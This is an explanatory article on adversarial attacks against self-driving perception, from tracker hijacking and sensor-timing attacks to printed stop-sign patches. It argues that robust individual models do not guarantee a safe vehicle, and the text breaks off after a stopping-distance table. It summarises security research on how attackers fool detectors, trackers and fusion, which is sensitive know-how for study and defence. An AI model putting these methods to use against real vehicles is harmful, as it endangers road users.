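# Robust models and unsafe systems: checking object detections against physical consistency in autonomous driving

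## How does a self-driving system perceive objects, and what is tested when a model is called robust?

In an autonomous vehicle, sensors measure the road, learned models detect objects in those measurements, and other programs estimate where each object is heading and choose how to steer and brake. For more than a decade, researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a learned model give a wrong answer, and they have built models that resist such changes. However, a resistant model is only one component of the driving system. Component-level robustness is how well one model keeps its output correct when someone disturbs its input within a stated limit. System-level safety is whether the whole vehicle avoids collisions and traffic violations in a stated driving scenario. Neither guarantees the other. Partly for that reason, some researchers have turned to a different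 kind of defence, which tests whether a reported object is physically plausible, for instance whether it moves as real objects do or blocks laser beams from reaching what is behind it.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving. They found that industry systems mostly used a modular design, with separate components for perception, localization (where the vehicle is), prediction (where others will be) and planning. Version 2.0.0 of Autoware, an open-source driving system, still uses a modular design by default. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose perception is under discussion.

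The cameras record a pedestrian as a patch of pixels. The LiDAR, a laser ranging sensor, times the reflections of its pulses and produces a point cloud, the set of 3D points from one scan. A detector, usually a neural network, turns each image or scan into a list of objects, each with a class ("pedestrian"), a bounding box and a confidence score. The software drops objects whose score is below a threshold. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, that threshold is 0.35 for the default LiDAR detector and 0.2 for one of the camera detectors. The LiDAR detector divides the space around the vehicle into cells 0.32 metres wide, so a pedestrian is about two cells across. An optional second detector uses cells half that width to find nearby pedestrians and cyclists.

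A single frame contains no velocity, and for that the system needs a tracker. The tracker links detections of one object across frames into a record called a track. Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, described a very lean version, SORT, which *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) treats as the foundation of the other trackers it compares. SORT stores the centre, area and aspect ratio of each object's box, together with the rates at which the centre and the area change. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a forecast with a noisy measurement, updates these values in every frame. For the horizontal position $u$ alone, with time counted in frames, the two steps look roughly like this:

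$$\hat{u}_t = u_{t-1} + \dot{u}_{t-1}, \qquad u_t = \hat{u}_t + K\,(z_t - \hat{u}_t)$$

The filter first forecasts the pedestrian's position using the last estimated velocity $\dot{u}$. It then shifts the forecast towards the newly detected position $z_t$ by a fraction $K$, the gain, which lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the forecast is uncertain relative to the measurement. The same correction adjusts the velocity, so a box detected to the left of the forecast also shifts the estimated velocity to the left.

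Before any correction, the tracker matches detections to tracks. SORT measures the overlap between each predicted box and each detected box as intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two equally tall boxes, each 40 pixels wide and offset sideways by 10 pixels, share 30 of the 50 pixel columns they cover, so their IoU is 0.6. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best one-to-one assignment, and SORT rejects any pair whose overlap is too small.

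The system confirms a new track only after the detector has found the object in $H$ frames, which filters out momentary false detections, and deletes it only after $R$ frames without a match, which keeps the track through momentary misses. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds for confirmation and 2 seconds for deletion, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list $H = 4$ and $R = 6$ for Baidu's Apollo, 3 and 5 for the older Autoware.AI, and 4 and 40 for a tracker from the research literature. If the detector loses the pedestrian for ten frames, Apollo and Autoware.AI delete the track, while the research tracker keeps it. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* uses time instead of frames, with a default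 track lifetime of one second. It also runs motion models for a pedestrian and a bicycle side by side because detectors confuse the two.

Fusion, the merging of results from several sensors, can happen before, inside or after the tracker. In Autoware 2.0.0, the tracker does most of the fusion and takes up to 12 streams of detections. Settings for each stream specify which values the tracker uses. For example, a cluster of laser points may start a new track, but the tracker does not rely on the cluster's size or orientation. An optional filter here already makes a simple physical comparison, discarding detections that contain no obstacle points.

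The prediction component estimates the pedestrian's future path, and the planner chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle. According to the Apollo 3.0 documentation, the controller then turns that trajectory into throttle and brake commands. The planner does not have to rely on the detector alone. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, it also receives the raw obstacle points, without class labels, so a pedestrian the detector misses may still appear to the planner as an obstacle.

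An end-to-end driving model replaces this chain with one neural network that maps sensor data to a trajectory without an explicit list of objects. Tesla and Wayve have both moved to this design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* warns that such networks are difficult to validate. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a hybrid model that is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road elements, which a separate check could in principle examine.

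### How an attacker can fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formulation that most later work uses. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

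$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct one, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. With the bound shown, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Such a change can be invisible to a person and still alter the output, because the attacker changes each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and the effects add up over thousands of pixels. The attack is called targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

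This formula describes a digital perturbation, in which the attacker edits the numbers that enter the model. An attacker seldom has that access on a road, so a physical attack changes the scene instead, with a printed patch on a sign or a car, or with a projector, as in an attack on single-object tracking that *ControlLoc* (2024) discusses. The limit on the perturbation is different too, because a patch covers a small region but may alter it as strongly as ink or light allows. The patch must keep working as distance, angle and lighting change. Jia and colleagues recount that adversarial images that fooled one detector throughout a digital sequence failed in most of it when tested physically, though by 2019 another group's stickers had reached a 72% success rate from a car driving at a steady 30 km/h.

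Sensor spoofing feeds the sensor false physical signals, such as laser pulses that imitate reflections. The attacker does not need to change anything in the scene, and a bound on pixel values is irrelevant to the attack. Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attack has to cross before it matters. The first is between what an attacker can physically do, such as adding a sticker or firing a laser, and the model's input. The second is between the model's error and a consequence for the vehicle.

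Attacks on perception pursue four goals, and it matters which one a paper means:

- Hiding removes a real object from the output. The vehicle may then drive into the pedestrian or past a stop sign.
- Creating adds an object that does not exist. A phantom obstacle can make the vehicle brake hard or leave it stuck in the road.
- Misclassifying keeps the object but changes its class or state, so that a red light becomes green.
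- Displacing keeps the object but moves its box. A parked car can seem to pull into the lane, or a car ahead can seem to leave it. A displaced box can also drag the object's track away with it, an effect that Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking.

The attack success rate is the share of trials or frames in which the attack achieves its goal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both the goal and the unit. An attack that hides a pedestrian in 70% of frames may hide her in hardly any drives, because the tracker keeps an object through $R$ missed frames.

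Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has only a similar model to practise on. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to circumvent it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) uses a similar definition. An attacker can know everything about a detector without being adaptive. For example, if the attacker doesn't know that the vehicle also checks how objects move, a failed attack is weak evidence that the check works well.

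### What a robustness figure asserts

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model stays correct for every change in $S$. Researchers cannot try every change, so they run a strong search and count the inputs for which it finds no error. The usual search, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into $S$ whenever it leaves. A better search might find errors on more inputs, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true one. To check for better attacks, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points for each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that no much better attack of this type exists, though they acknowledged that it does not rule out an isolated one.

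Their results from 2017 show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. A model for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate under the strongest white-box attack they ran and more than 64% accurate under weaker black-box attacks.

A certificate asserts something stronger. It is a proof that no change within a given distance of a particular input can alter the model's answer, whatever search the attacker uses. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the model names most often. Yan and Yin restate the main theorem. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top class comes up with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, then the answer cannot change within the radius

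$$R_{\text{cert}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The radius uses the ordinary Euclidean distance between two images, the square root of the summed squared differences. Since the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

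For example, with pixel values between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. A small sticker that changes 1,000 pixel values by 0.5 each moves the image a distance of about 15.8, some 25 times the radius, so the certificate does not cover it. A companion theorem shows that this information alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger change, some model has the same class probabilities and gives a different answer.

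Robust accuracy and certificates share three limits.

The perturbation set $S$ is the most familiar. Both claims cover only the changes in $S$. A model that is robust to faint noise across the whole image may fail on a sticker, so certified defences against patches use a different set. Neither of these sets of image changes covers false points in a LiDAR scan.

The metric also limits the claim, because a model's output can become worse for driving and still be scored as correct. The pedestrian benchmark that Bewley and colleagues used counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%. If overlap means intersection over union (IoU), a box 40 pixels wide can shift sideways by 13 pixels, about a third of its width, and still count. A certificate for a class label is narrower still, because it guarantees the label "pedestrian" but not the pedestrian's location.

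Finally, the inputs used to measure robustness differ from the mix a vehicle meets on the road. Robust accuracy is an average over a test set, and a certificate applies only to the input for which it was computed. Wang and colleagues calculated the distribution of image sizes for a car that approaches a stop sign at constant speed. An object of real size $\ell$ at distance $D$ appears in the image with size $s = f\ell/D$, where $f$ is the focal length, so the number of frames at each size falls as $1/s^2$. The camera records a quarter as many frames with the sign around 100 pixels as around 50. Earlier attack papers had sampled the sizes evenly, so their attacks were optimised for a distribution that does not match such an approach.

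### What a claim about the vehicle needs

To judge whether an attack endangers the vehicle, one has to describe more than the detection model. Wang and colleagues call the full description a system model and divide it into three parts. The driving software includes everything downstream of the detector: the tracker, planner and controller. The vehicle's physical properties include how hard it can brake, how fast it can steer and where its sensors sit. The driving scenario specifies the speed, the lane, the position of the object, the traffic rules and the outcome that counts as failure.

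The pedestrian at 30 metres shows why all three are necessary. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the maximum that Wang and colleagues assume, stops in about 15 metres. The system then has roughly 1.1 seconds to find the pedestrian and start braking, ignoring delays in the software and the brakes. At their gentler rate of 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 26 metres to stop, which leaves less than 0.3 seconds. A tracker that waits 6 frames at 30 frames per second before it confirms an object uses 0.2 seconds of that. The same detector, with the same robust accuracy, could therefore find the pedestrian in time in one car but not in another.

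Success is then measured by the share of drives in which the vehicle hits the pedestrian or crosses the stop line, rather than by a share of frames or images. Measuring this properly requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If the car slows down early, the camera captures more frames of the pedestrian before the braking point, so the detector has more chances to recover from a miss than it would with a fixed recording.

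## How can each model be robust and the whole system still fail?

A robustness result limits how often one model errs under one set of disturbances, but it does not limit how often the vehicle fails. The vehicle can fail because of a disturbance outside that set, and it can also fail while the model's output is correct.

The argument can also be written in terms of probabilities. Suppose an attacker causes some disturbance $\delta$ during a drive. Let $F$ mean that the vehicle fails, $E$ that the model errs, and $S$ the set of disturbances that the robustness result covers. Then

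$$P(F) = P(F, E, \delta \in S) + P(F, \neg E, \delta \in S) + P(F, \delta \notin S)$$

The robustness result caps the first term and leaves the other two open.

Suppose a camera detector errs on at most 1% of images, however an attacker changes the pixels within the perturbation bound. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one image decides each drive. An attacker who changes pixels in 1,000 drives then causes at most about 10 failures through detector errors. A second attacker leaves the pixels alone and makes the image reach the fusion step late. If this works half of the time, 500 of 1,000 drives fail. The detector's error rate is still at most 1%, because unchanged pixels are within the bound and the detector correctly found the objects in the images it received. These failures fall under the second term. For a model that takes an image and a laser scan together as one input, the same attack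 falls under the third term, because a scan from the wrong moment can differ from the right one by far more than a perturbation bound allows.

Robustness results for every model in the chain support a conclusion about the whole system only if the errors that one model may still make stay within the disturbances that the next can handle. Under a 50% overlap rule, a detection can be off by a third of the car's length and still count as correct, which is 1.5 metres for a 4.5-metre car. A trajectory predictor may tolerate much less. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) shifted the ego vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre. The predictor then wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the ego vehicle, although detection and tracking worked correctly. This one representative scene shows that robust models don't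 guarantee a safe system, but the paper gives no success rate, so we don't know how often such failures would occur.

### Tracks that stay wrong after the detector recovers

Tracker hijacking, an attack Jia and colleagues described in 2019, works through the Kalman filter's correction step. Suppose a stationary car appears as a box 100 pixels wide at horizontal position 500, and the filter adds half of the gap between the detected and forecast positions to its position estimate and 30% of it to its velocity estimate. For three frames, the attacker places the detected box 30 pixels beyond the forecast one. The detected and forecast boxes still have an IoU of 0.54, so the tracker accepts the match.

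| Frame | Forecast position | Detected position | Corrected position | Velocity (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 530 | 515 | 9 |
| 2 | 524 | 554 | 539 | 18 |
| 3 | 557 | 587 | 572 | 27 |
| 4 | 599 | 500 (correct) | no match | 27 |

In the fourth frame the detector is right again, but the tracker rejects the real box because it shares only one pixel column with the forecast. The old track continues sideways at 27 pixels per frame. With the settings that Jia and colleagues cite, the tracker takes 0.2 seconds to give the real car a new track and keeps the false one for up to 2 seconds. A detector benchmark would record only two errors, because the first displaced box still overlaps the true one by more than 50%.

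Jia and colleagues reported that, on recorded driving videos, altering three frames on average made the tracker move an object into or out of the vehicle's path nearly 100% of the time. Attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. These rates measure errors in the tracker's output, not crashes.

A cooling-shrinking attack removes a track instead of moving it. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) explains that some trackers use a neural network that separates the target's pixels from the background and then searches for the target in a limited region. In a hijacking attack, the perturbation shifts the search to a region the attacker has chosen, whereas in cooling-shrinking it leaves no region to search, so the tracker loses the target. The paper's example is an intruder who evades an automated surveillance camera. In a vehicle, the tracker would lose a car or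 pedestrian that is still in view.

Defences built for detectors can miss both attacks. A hijacked track can resemble an ordinary lane change, so checking whether the object moves like a car would not reveal the attack. Muller and colleagues also discuss an earlier defence that adds noise to cancel the attacker's perturbation. When there is no attack to cancel, the noise can itself hijack the track, so a measure meant to make one component more robust introduces a new fault.

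It is unclear how far these results apply to a vehicle with several sensors. Zhang and colleagues point out that most attacks on trackers assume that detections come from a camera alone. These attacks also need errors that persist over several frames.

### Attacks on trackers with memory

Newer trackers replace the Kalman filter with learned memory. For each object, they carry forward a query, a vector that encodes the object's appearance and motion, and a neural network updates it in every frame. Some also have a separate long-term memory. This helps when people or cars block each other from view, but it can also let errors persist.

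In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on five trackers of this type. The first fills the tracker with false objects that persist over time. These trackers have a fixed number of queries, so each false object takes up a query that might be needed for a real one. The second makes an object's current query unlike its previous one, so the tracker can no longer connect the object to its history.

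They mainly report HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), a score from 0 to 100 that combines two abilities. Detection accuracy (DetA) measures how well the tracker finds the objects, and association accuracy (AssA) how well it keeps each object's identity over time. At a given overlap threshold $\alpha$,

$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \text{AssA}_\alpha}$$

and the final score is an average over thresholds. A tracker that finds everyone but keeps confusing them therefore scores poorly. On MOT20, a benchmark of dense pedestrian crowds, the memory attack reduced the HOTA of a tracker called MeMOTR from 69.61 to 37.70 and raised its rate of identity switches roughly tenfold. The flooding attack reduced MOTRv2 from 59.56 to 29.64.

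The second of those results is weaker evidence for the new attack than it seems, because an older attack that creates false detections lowered MOTRv2's score to 29.25. But the older attack lowered MeMOTR's score only to 62.51, so the new method matters most for trackers with a stronger memory.

In one example, the researchers altered only the tenth frame of a video, and MeMOTR dropped all its tracks. It didn't start new ones until the 25th frame, although every frame in between was clean. During that time, about half a second of video, the input contained no perturbation for a robustness bound to cover.

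These results come from pedestrian videos, and nobody drove a car that used these trackers. The attack also required full access to the tracker and about 3 seconds of computing per frame, so an attacker could not compute it in real time in this form. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated two physical versions, one using sound to blur the camera image and the other using electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes. On MOT20, one older tracker lost up to 19 points, but the other four lost only about 5 to 8.

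### Correct measurements from different moments

A fusion system has to decide which camera image belongs with which laser scan. The sensors record at different rates, so the software pairs messages by their timestamps. Let $t_C$ and $t_L$ be the timestamps on an image and a scan, and $u_C$ and $u_L$ the moments when the sensors really captured them. The software accepts a pair if

$$|t_C - t_L| \le \tau$$

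where $\tau$ is a tolerance, for example 0.1 seconds. However, what matters for perception is $|u_C - u_L|$. As long as the clocks and messages are honest, the two differences are almost the same.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes DejaVu, an attack that puts images and scans out of sync. The attacker interferes with the clocks, timestamps or messages inside the vehicle but leaves the images and scans themselves unchanged. The software then combines a current image with an old scan, or the reverse, and the pair passes the timestamp test.

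The researchers measured detection with mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls with missed objects, false objects and badly placed boxes. Delaying the LiDAR data by one frame cut the score of MVXNet, a fusion model, from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera data had almost no effect on this model. BEVFusion's score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with a one-frame LiDAR delay, and to 9.6 when both sensors were a frame late. BEVFusion is the more recent model.

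I would not read the first of these numbers as "the system stopped seeing cars", and neither should a planner's designer. 

The scans in this dataset are about 0.1 seconds apart. If the distance to another car changes at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), a scan that is one frame old puts the car about 1.3 metres from its true position. Under a strict overlap rule, such a box is a complete miss, but a planner might still brake for it. Oddly, BEVFusion's score for cars also stays at 30.5 whether the LiDAR is one frame late or five, although objects move further in five frames.

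Tracking depended on the other sensor, the camera. Shahriar and colleagues measured it with MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), which starts at 100 and subtracts the share of misses, false objects and identity switches. Delaying the camera by three frames cut the score for cars from 82.1 to 22.1, or 73%, while the same delay in the LiDAR data left it at 81.3. The score was still 80.9 when both sensors were five frames late, so it can stay high even when the output is too late to be useful. At 10 frames per second, five frames is half a second, in which a vehicle at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres.

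The researchers tested how the attack affects driving by replaying old LiDAR scans with new timestamps in a simulation that ran the full Autoware system. In one scenario, the ego vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. These demonstrations do not provide a failure rate over many drives. The attack also requires access to the vehicle's internal network, and the researchers have not tried it on a real vehicle, where ordinary variation in network delays could make the attack harder to control.

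DejaVu is a problem for physical consistency checks as well as for robust models. Because an old scan is genuine, its objects have plausible shapes and block the laser as they should. Shahriar and colleagues argue that several earlier defences would miss the attack because they check the data's content but not its age. They propose a detector that learns how similar camera and LiDAR features normally are over three consecutive pairs. With constant delays, it ranked an attacked sample as more suspicious than an attack-free one 97% of the time on one dataset and 99% on the other, compared with 92% and 88% with random delays. They did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

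### Small shifts that become false movements

Prediction can turn a small position error into a large one. If a box shifts by $e$ metres between two measurements that are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, the object appears to move at $e/\Delta t$. A simple predictor that assumes constant velocity will then misplace the object by

$$\frac{e\,T}{\Delta t}$$

after $T$ seconds. For example, a sideways shift of 0.3 metres over half a second becomes 1.8 metres after 3 seconds, enough for a parked car to appear to pull into the lane. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the shifted box still has an IoU of 0.71 with the true one, so most detection benchmarks would count it as correct. Learned predictors use a longer history and do not follow this formula exactly, but they also infer movement from changes in position.

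In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) created such shifts by placing pieces of cardboard near a parked car. The cardboard adds points to the LiDAR scan, which changes the position, size and heading of the car's box. The attacker aims to make the parked car's predicted path cross the ego vehicle's planned path, so that the planner brakes, accelerates or changes lane to avoid a collision that would not have happened.

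Their first experiment shows that a prediction error alone is not enough to cause harm. With cardboard in random positions, the predictor forecast that the parked car would move, but away from the ego vehicle. An exhaustive search found positions that made the ego vehicle brake suddenly, but the effect disappeared when it approached at a higher speed. The researchers therefore designed the attack around one point on the road, where the current scan looks the same at any speed. On the nuScenes driving dataset, the attack reached a collision rate of up to 63%. This figure probably describes how often the predicted and planned paths crossed, rather than how often cars would crash, because the attack works through falsely predicted collisions. The researchers also tested the attack on a real car of their own.

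The attacker in this study has full knowledge of the detector, tracker and predictor, but a production system may arrange those parts differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo smooths an object's path before prediction and may skip prediction if the object moves too slowly. A parked car with a slightly unstable box would then get no predicted path. A simple rule between two components could block this attack without making any of the learned models more robust.

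### A crash without an attacker

Rules between components can also cause a failure. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving system did.

The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its classification changed several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time it changed, the prediction component stopped using her earlier positions, which showed her moving steadily across the road. It predicted no movement for an object newly classified as "other", and a path that suited the class for one newly classified as a bicycle or vehicle.

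At 44 mph, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 1.6 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. The system first detected her about four seconds before that point, but only identified her as being in the vehicle's path 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop. A further rule then delayed any braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The vehicle hit her at 39 mph.

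The classifier was repeatedly wrong, so this is not a case in which every model was right. However, the sensors detected the pedestrian early and kept detecting her, and a system that kept her motion history when her classification changed could still have predicted the crossing. The software was only part of the explanation. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators.

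An attacker could try to cause the same fault on purpose. Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in recorded data and gave the result to a common tracker. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and, after half a second, discarded the car's track and its history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the real car had no predicted path. Autoware's parallel motion models for pedestrians and bicycles guard against one version of this problem.

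### Tracing routes through the system

These cases have different causes, and knowing that each model is robust would not reveal any of them. Zhang and colleagues propose the System Error Propagation Graph as a way to search systematically for such routes to failure. They reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones, and drew a graph for each attack.

Each node in the graph stands for an attacker's physical action, an error in a component or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold before the error can spread. The conditions depend on ratings of the error's precision (how closely the attacker controls it), continuity (how reliably it persists across frames) and intensity. They also depend on how far from the vehicle the error appears, whether it changes over time and whether the victim vehicle is moving. General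 rules describe how components change these ratings. For example, an attack that succeeds in less than 90% of frames gets at most medium continuity, but a tracker can raise this to high because it fills gaps between frames.

The worked example is a false vehicle that an attacker creates by LiDAR spoofing. In a direct attack, the false vehicle must appear close in front of the ego vehicle to trigger hard braking. This is difficult because nearby objects reflect many laser points and modern sensors resist such spoofing, particularly within 5 metres. In an indirect attack, the false vehicle appears further away and moves. The tracker assigns it a track, the predictor extends that track into the ego vehicle's path, and the planner brakes. The indirect attack involves more components but demands less of the attacker's equipment. Testing only the detector would not reveal this difference.

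Six of the eight findings that Zhang and colleagues draw from these graphs give reasons to doubt published attacks:

- Sensor fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder, but only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localization had faced it in an evaluation.
- Weather, lighting and limited knowledge of the target make an attacker's errors less precise.
- Some attacks must succeed in many consecutive frames. In an earlier study of prediction, misleading the model over six frames was much harder than over one.
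- An error usually has to appear close to the vehicle to cause hard braking or a collision, and close objects are harder to fake or hide.
- Real driving systems contain rules and alternative algorithms that simplified test systems leave out.
- Indirect errors, such as misread signs, delays and wrong predictions, cause harm only in particular traffic situations.

The other two findings are about how errors spread. Tracking and prediction can amplify a detection error if it is precise and persistent enough. Localization errors can affect detection, prediction and planning, because all three use the vehicle's estimated position.

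From unused or little-studied links in the graph, the survey derives 12 further attack vectors. The table gives them in brief.

| Vector | What the attacker disturbs | How the failure develops |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | An object's class, repeatedly | The tracker drops the track and its history |
| N2 | Camera and LiDAR processing times | Fusion combines different moments |
| N3 | Satellite positioning or motion sensors | A wrong vehicle position misleads prediction |
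| N4 | LiDAR points | The tracker follows a wrong path or loses the object |
| N5 | LiDAR points | A wrong class leads to unsuitable driving |
| N6 | A physical object that both sensors measure | The wrong class survives fusion |
| N7 | Camera images, LiDAR points or both | An error grows from detection to prediction |
| N8 | The camera, through sound or electromagnetic signals | Blur makes the tracker lose or swap objects |
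| N9 | Camera and LiDAR together | Fusion has no unaffected sensor for comparison |
| N10 | Satellite positioning and motion sensors together | The same happens to localization |
| N11 | Perception, in a way that suits the planner's rules | False objects beside the road stop the vehicle |
| N12 | Several sensors in sequence | The vehicle stays blocked, for example at an intersection |

Zhang and colleagues tested only N1 to N3, using recorded data from nuScenes, so the other nine are still hypotheses. In the N2 test, a one-second LiDAR delay made a fusion model miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

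The method helps find possible routes, but it cannot rank them by probability or show that a list is complete. Experts draw the graphs by hand and judge conditions such as "medium precision" qualitatively. In a pilot study with 15 security researchers, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each aspect of correctness, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. Each participant reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well, so the study provides little evidence about routes that nobody has published. The survey also excludes end-to-end driving models and network attacks on connected vehicles, so it probably would not cover a version of DejaVu that enters through the vehicle's remote connection.

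### What a more robust model still prevents

Even so, there is a good argument for component robustness. Tracker hijacking begins with a displaced detection, and the attack on an object's class begins with a wrong label, so a detector that resists both errors stops these attacks at the first step. Many routes in the graph require errors that are both precise and continuous, and a more robust model makes an attacker's errors less so.

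Even a partial improvement in a detector's robustness can help when an attack needs several successes in a row. Suppose a false object must appear in six consecutive frames before the tracker confirms it. If the attack succeeds in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, it succeeds in all six about 53% of the time. At 50% per frame, that falls to 1.6%. The independence assumption is weak, though. A patch that fools a detector in one frame will often fool it in the next, because the patch, the detector and most of the scene are the same.

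Randomisation is one way to weaken that connection. AdROD, from August 2026, is a current example that uses randomised ensembles of detectors. The general idea is that an attacker cannot tailor a perturbation to one model if chance decides which models process the image. For example, if a patch fools only one of three detectors and the system picks a detector at random for every frame, the patch works in about a third of frames. It works in all six frames of a given six-frame run about once in 729 tries. Over five seconds of video at 30 frames per second, the chance of at least one such run is roughly 12%. That is far better than a fixed detector that the patch always fools, but it is not negligible. If the patch fools all three detectors, random selection does not help.

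An ensemble also improves only the detector's output. If the image is late, the ensemble will correctly report where objects used to be, and it cannot fix a wrong vehicle position or a rule that discards motion history. Random selection could even make tracking harder, because small differences between detectors' boxes or classes will make a steady object appear to shift or change type from frame to frame. The effect depends on how the tracker handles such changes, so an evaluation of a randomised detector would need to include the tracker and predictor that use its results.

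## When one model is fooled, does the vehicle fail?

Fooling one model sometimes makes the vehicle fail, but the share of frames in which an attack fools the detector is a poor predictor of when. The clearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who took published attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector, measured how well each worked at different distances on a real road, and then tested whether a simulated car still stopped. The most successful attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over distance, yet the car stopped in every run. When the researchers redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs.

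### Five attacks, no violations

All the attacks use printed patches on the sign. The original teams could not supply their source code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt two of the attacks, RP2 and FTE. For a third, SIB, they printed images that its inventors had shared. They checked their version of RP2 by repeating its original outdoor test within 30 feet (9 metres) of the sign. Their version succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with the published 63.5%.

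In earlier tests the camera moved straight towards the sign, but a real stop sign stands at the roadside. Wang and colleagues therefore filmed along the driving direction, using a phone on sunny days, from 45 metres to 4 metres away. They divided this distance into nine ranges and calculated a detection rate for each from at least 400 frames. In this footage, RP2 hid the sign in only 10% of frames taken 5 to 10 metres away.

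The researchers then used a driving simulator that supplied correct detections of the sign, which they dropped at random as often as the real detector had missed the sign at that distance. The rest of the software resembled a working system, with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They ran the car ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph and counted a violation whenever it crossed the stop line.

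None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation. The component-level averages make the attacks look stronger than they were, because detectors also miss unaltered signs that are far away. The third column below averages the measured rates for unaltered signs in the same way.

| Detector | Attack | Unaltered sign missed | Attacked sign missed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
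| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

Most of the 71.2% therefore did not result from the attack. YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and RP2 raised the average by less than 5 percentage points. SIB barely worked on Faster R-CNN, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used a differently trained version of it.

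Ten runs is also a small sample. A car that commits no violations in ten runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

### Why the place of an error matters

A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. The table applies this to the two decelerations that Wang and colleagues assume, 6 and 3.4 metres per second squared.

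| Speed | Stopping distance, hard braking | Stopping distance, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 20 m | 36 m |

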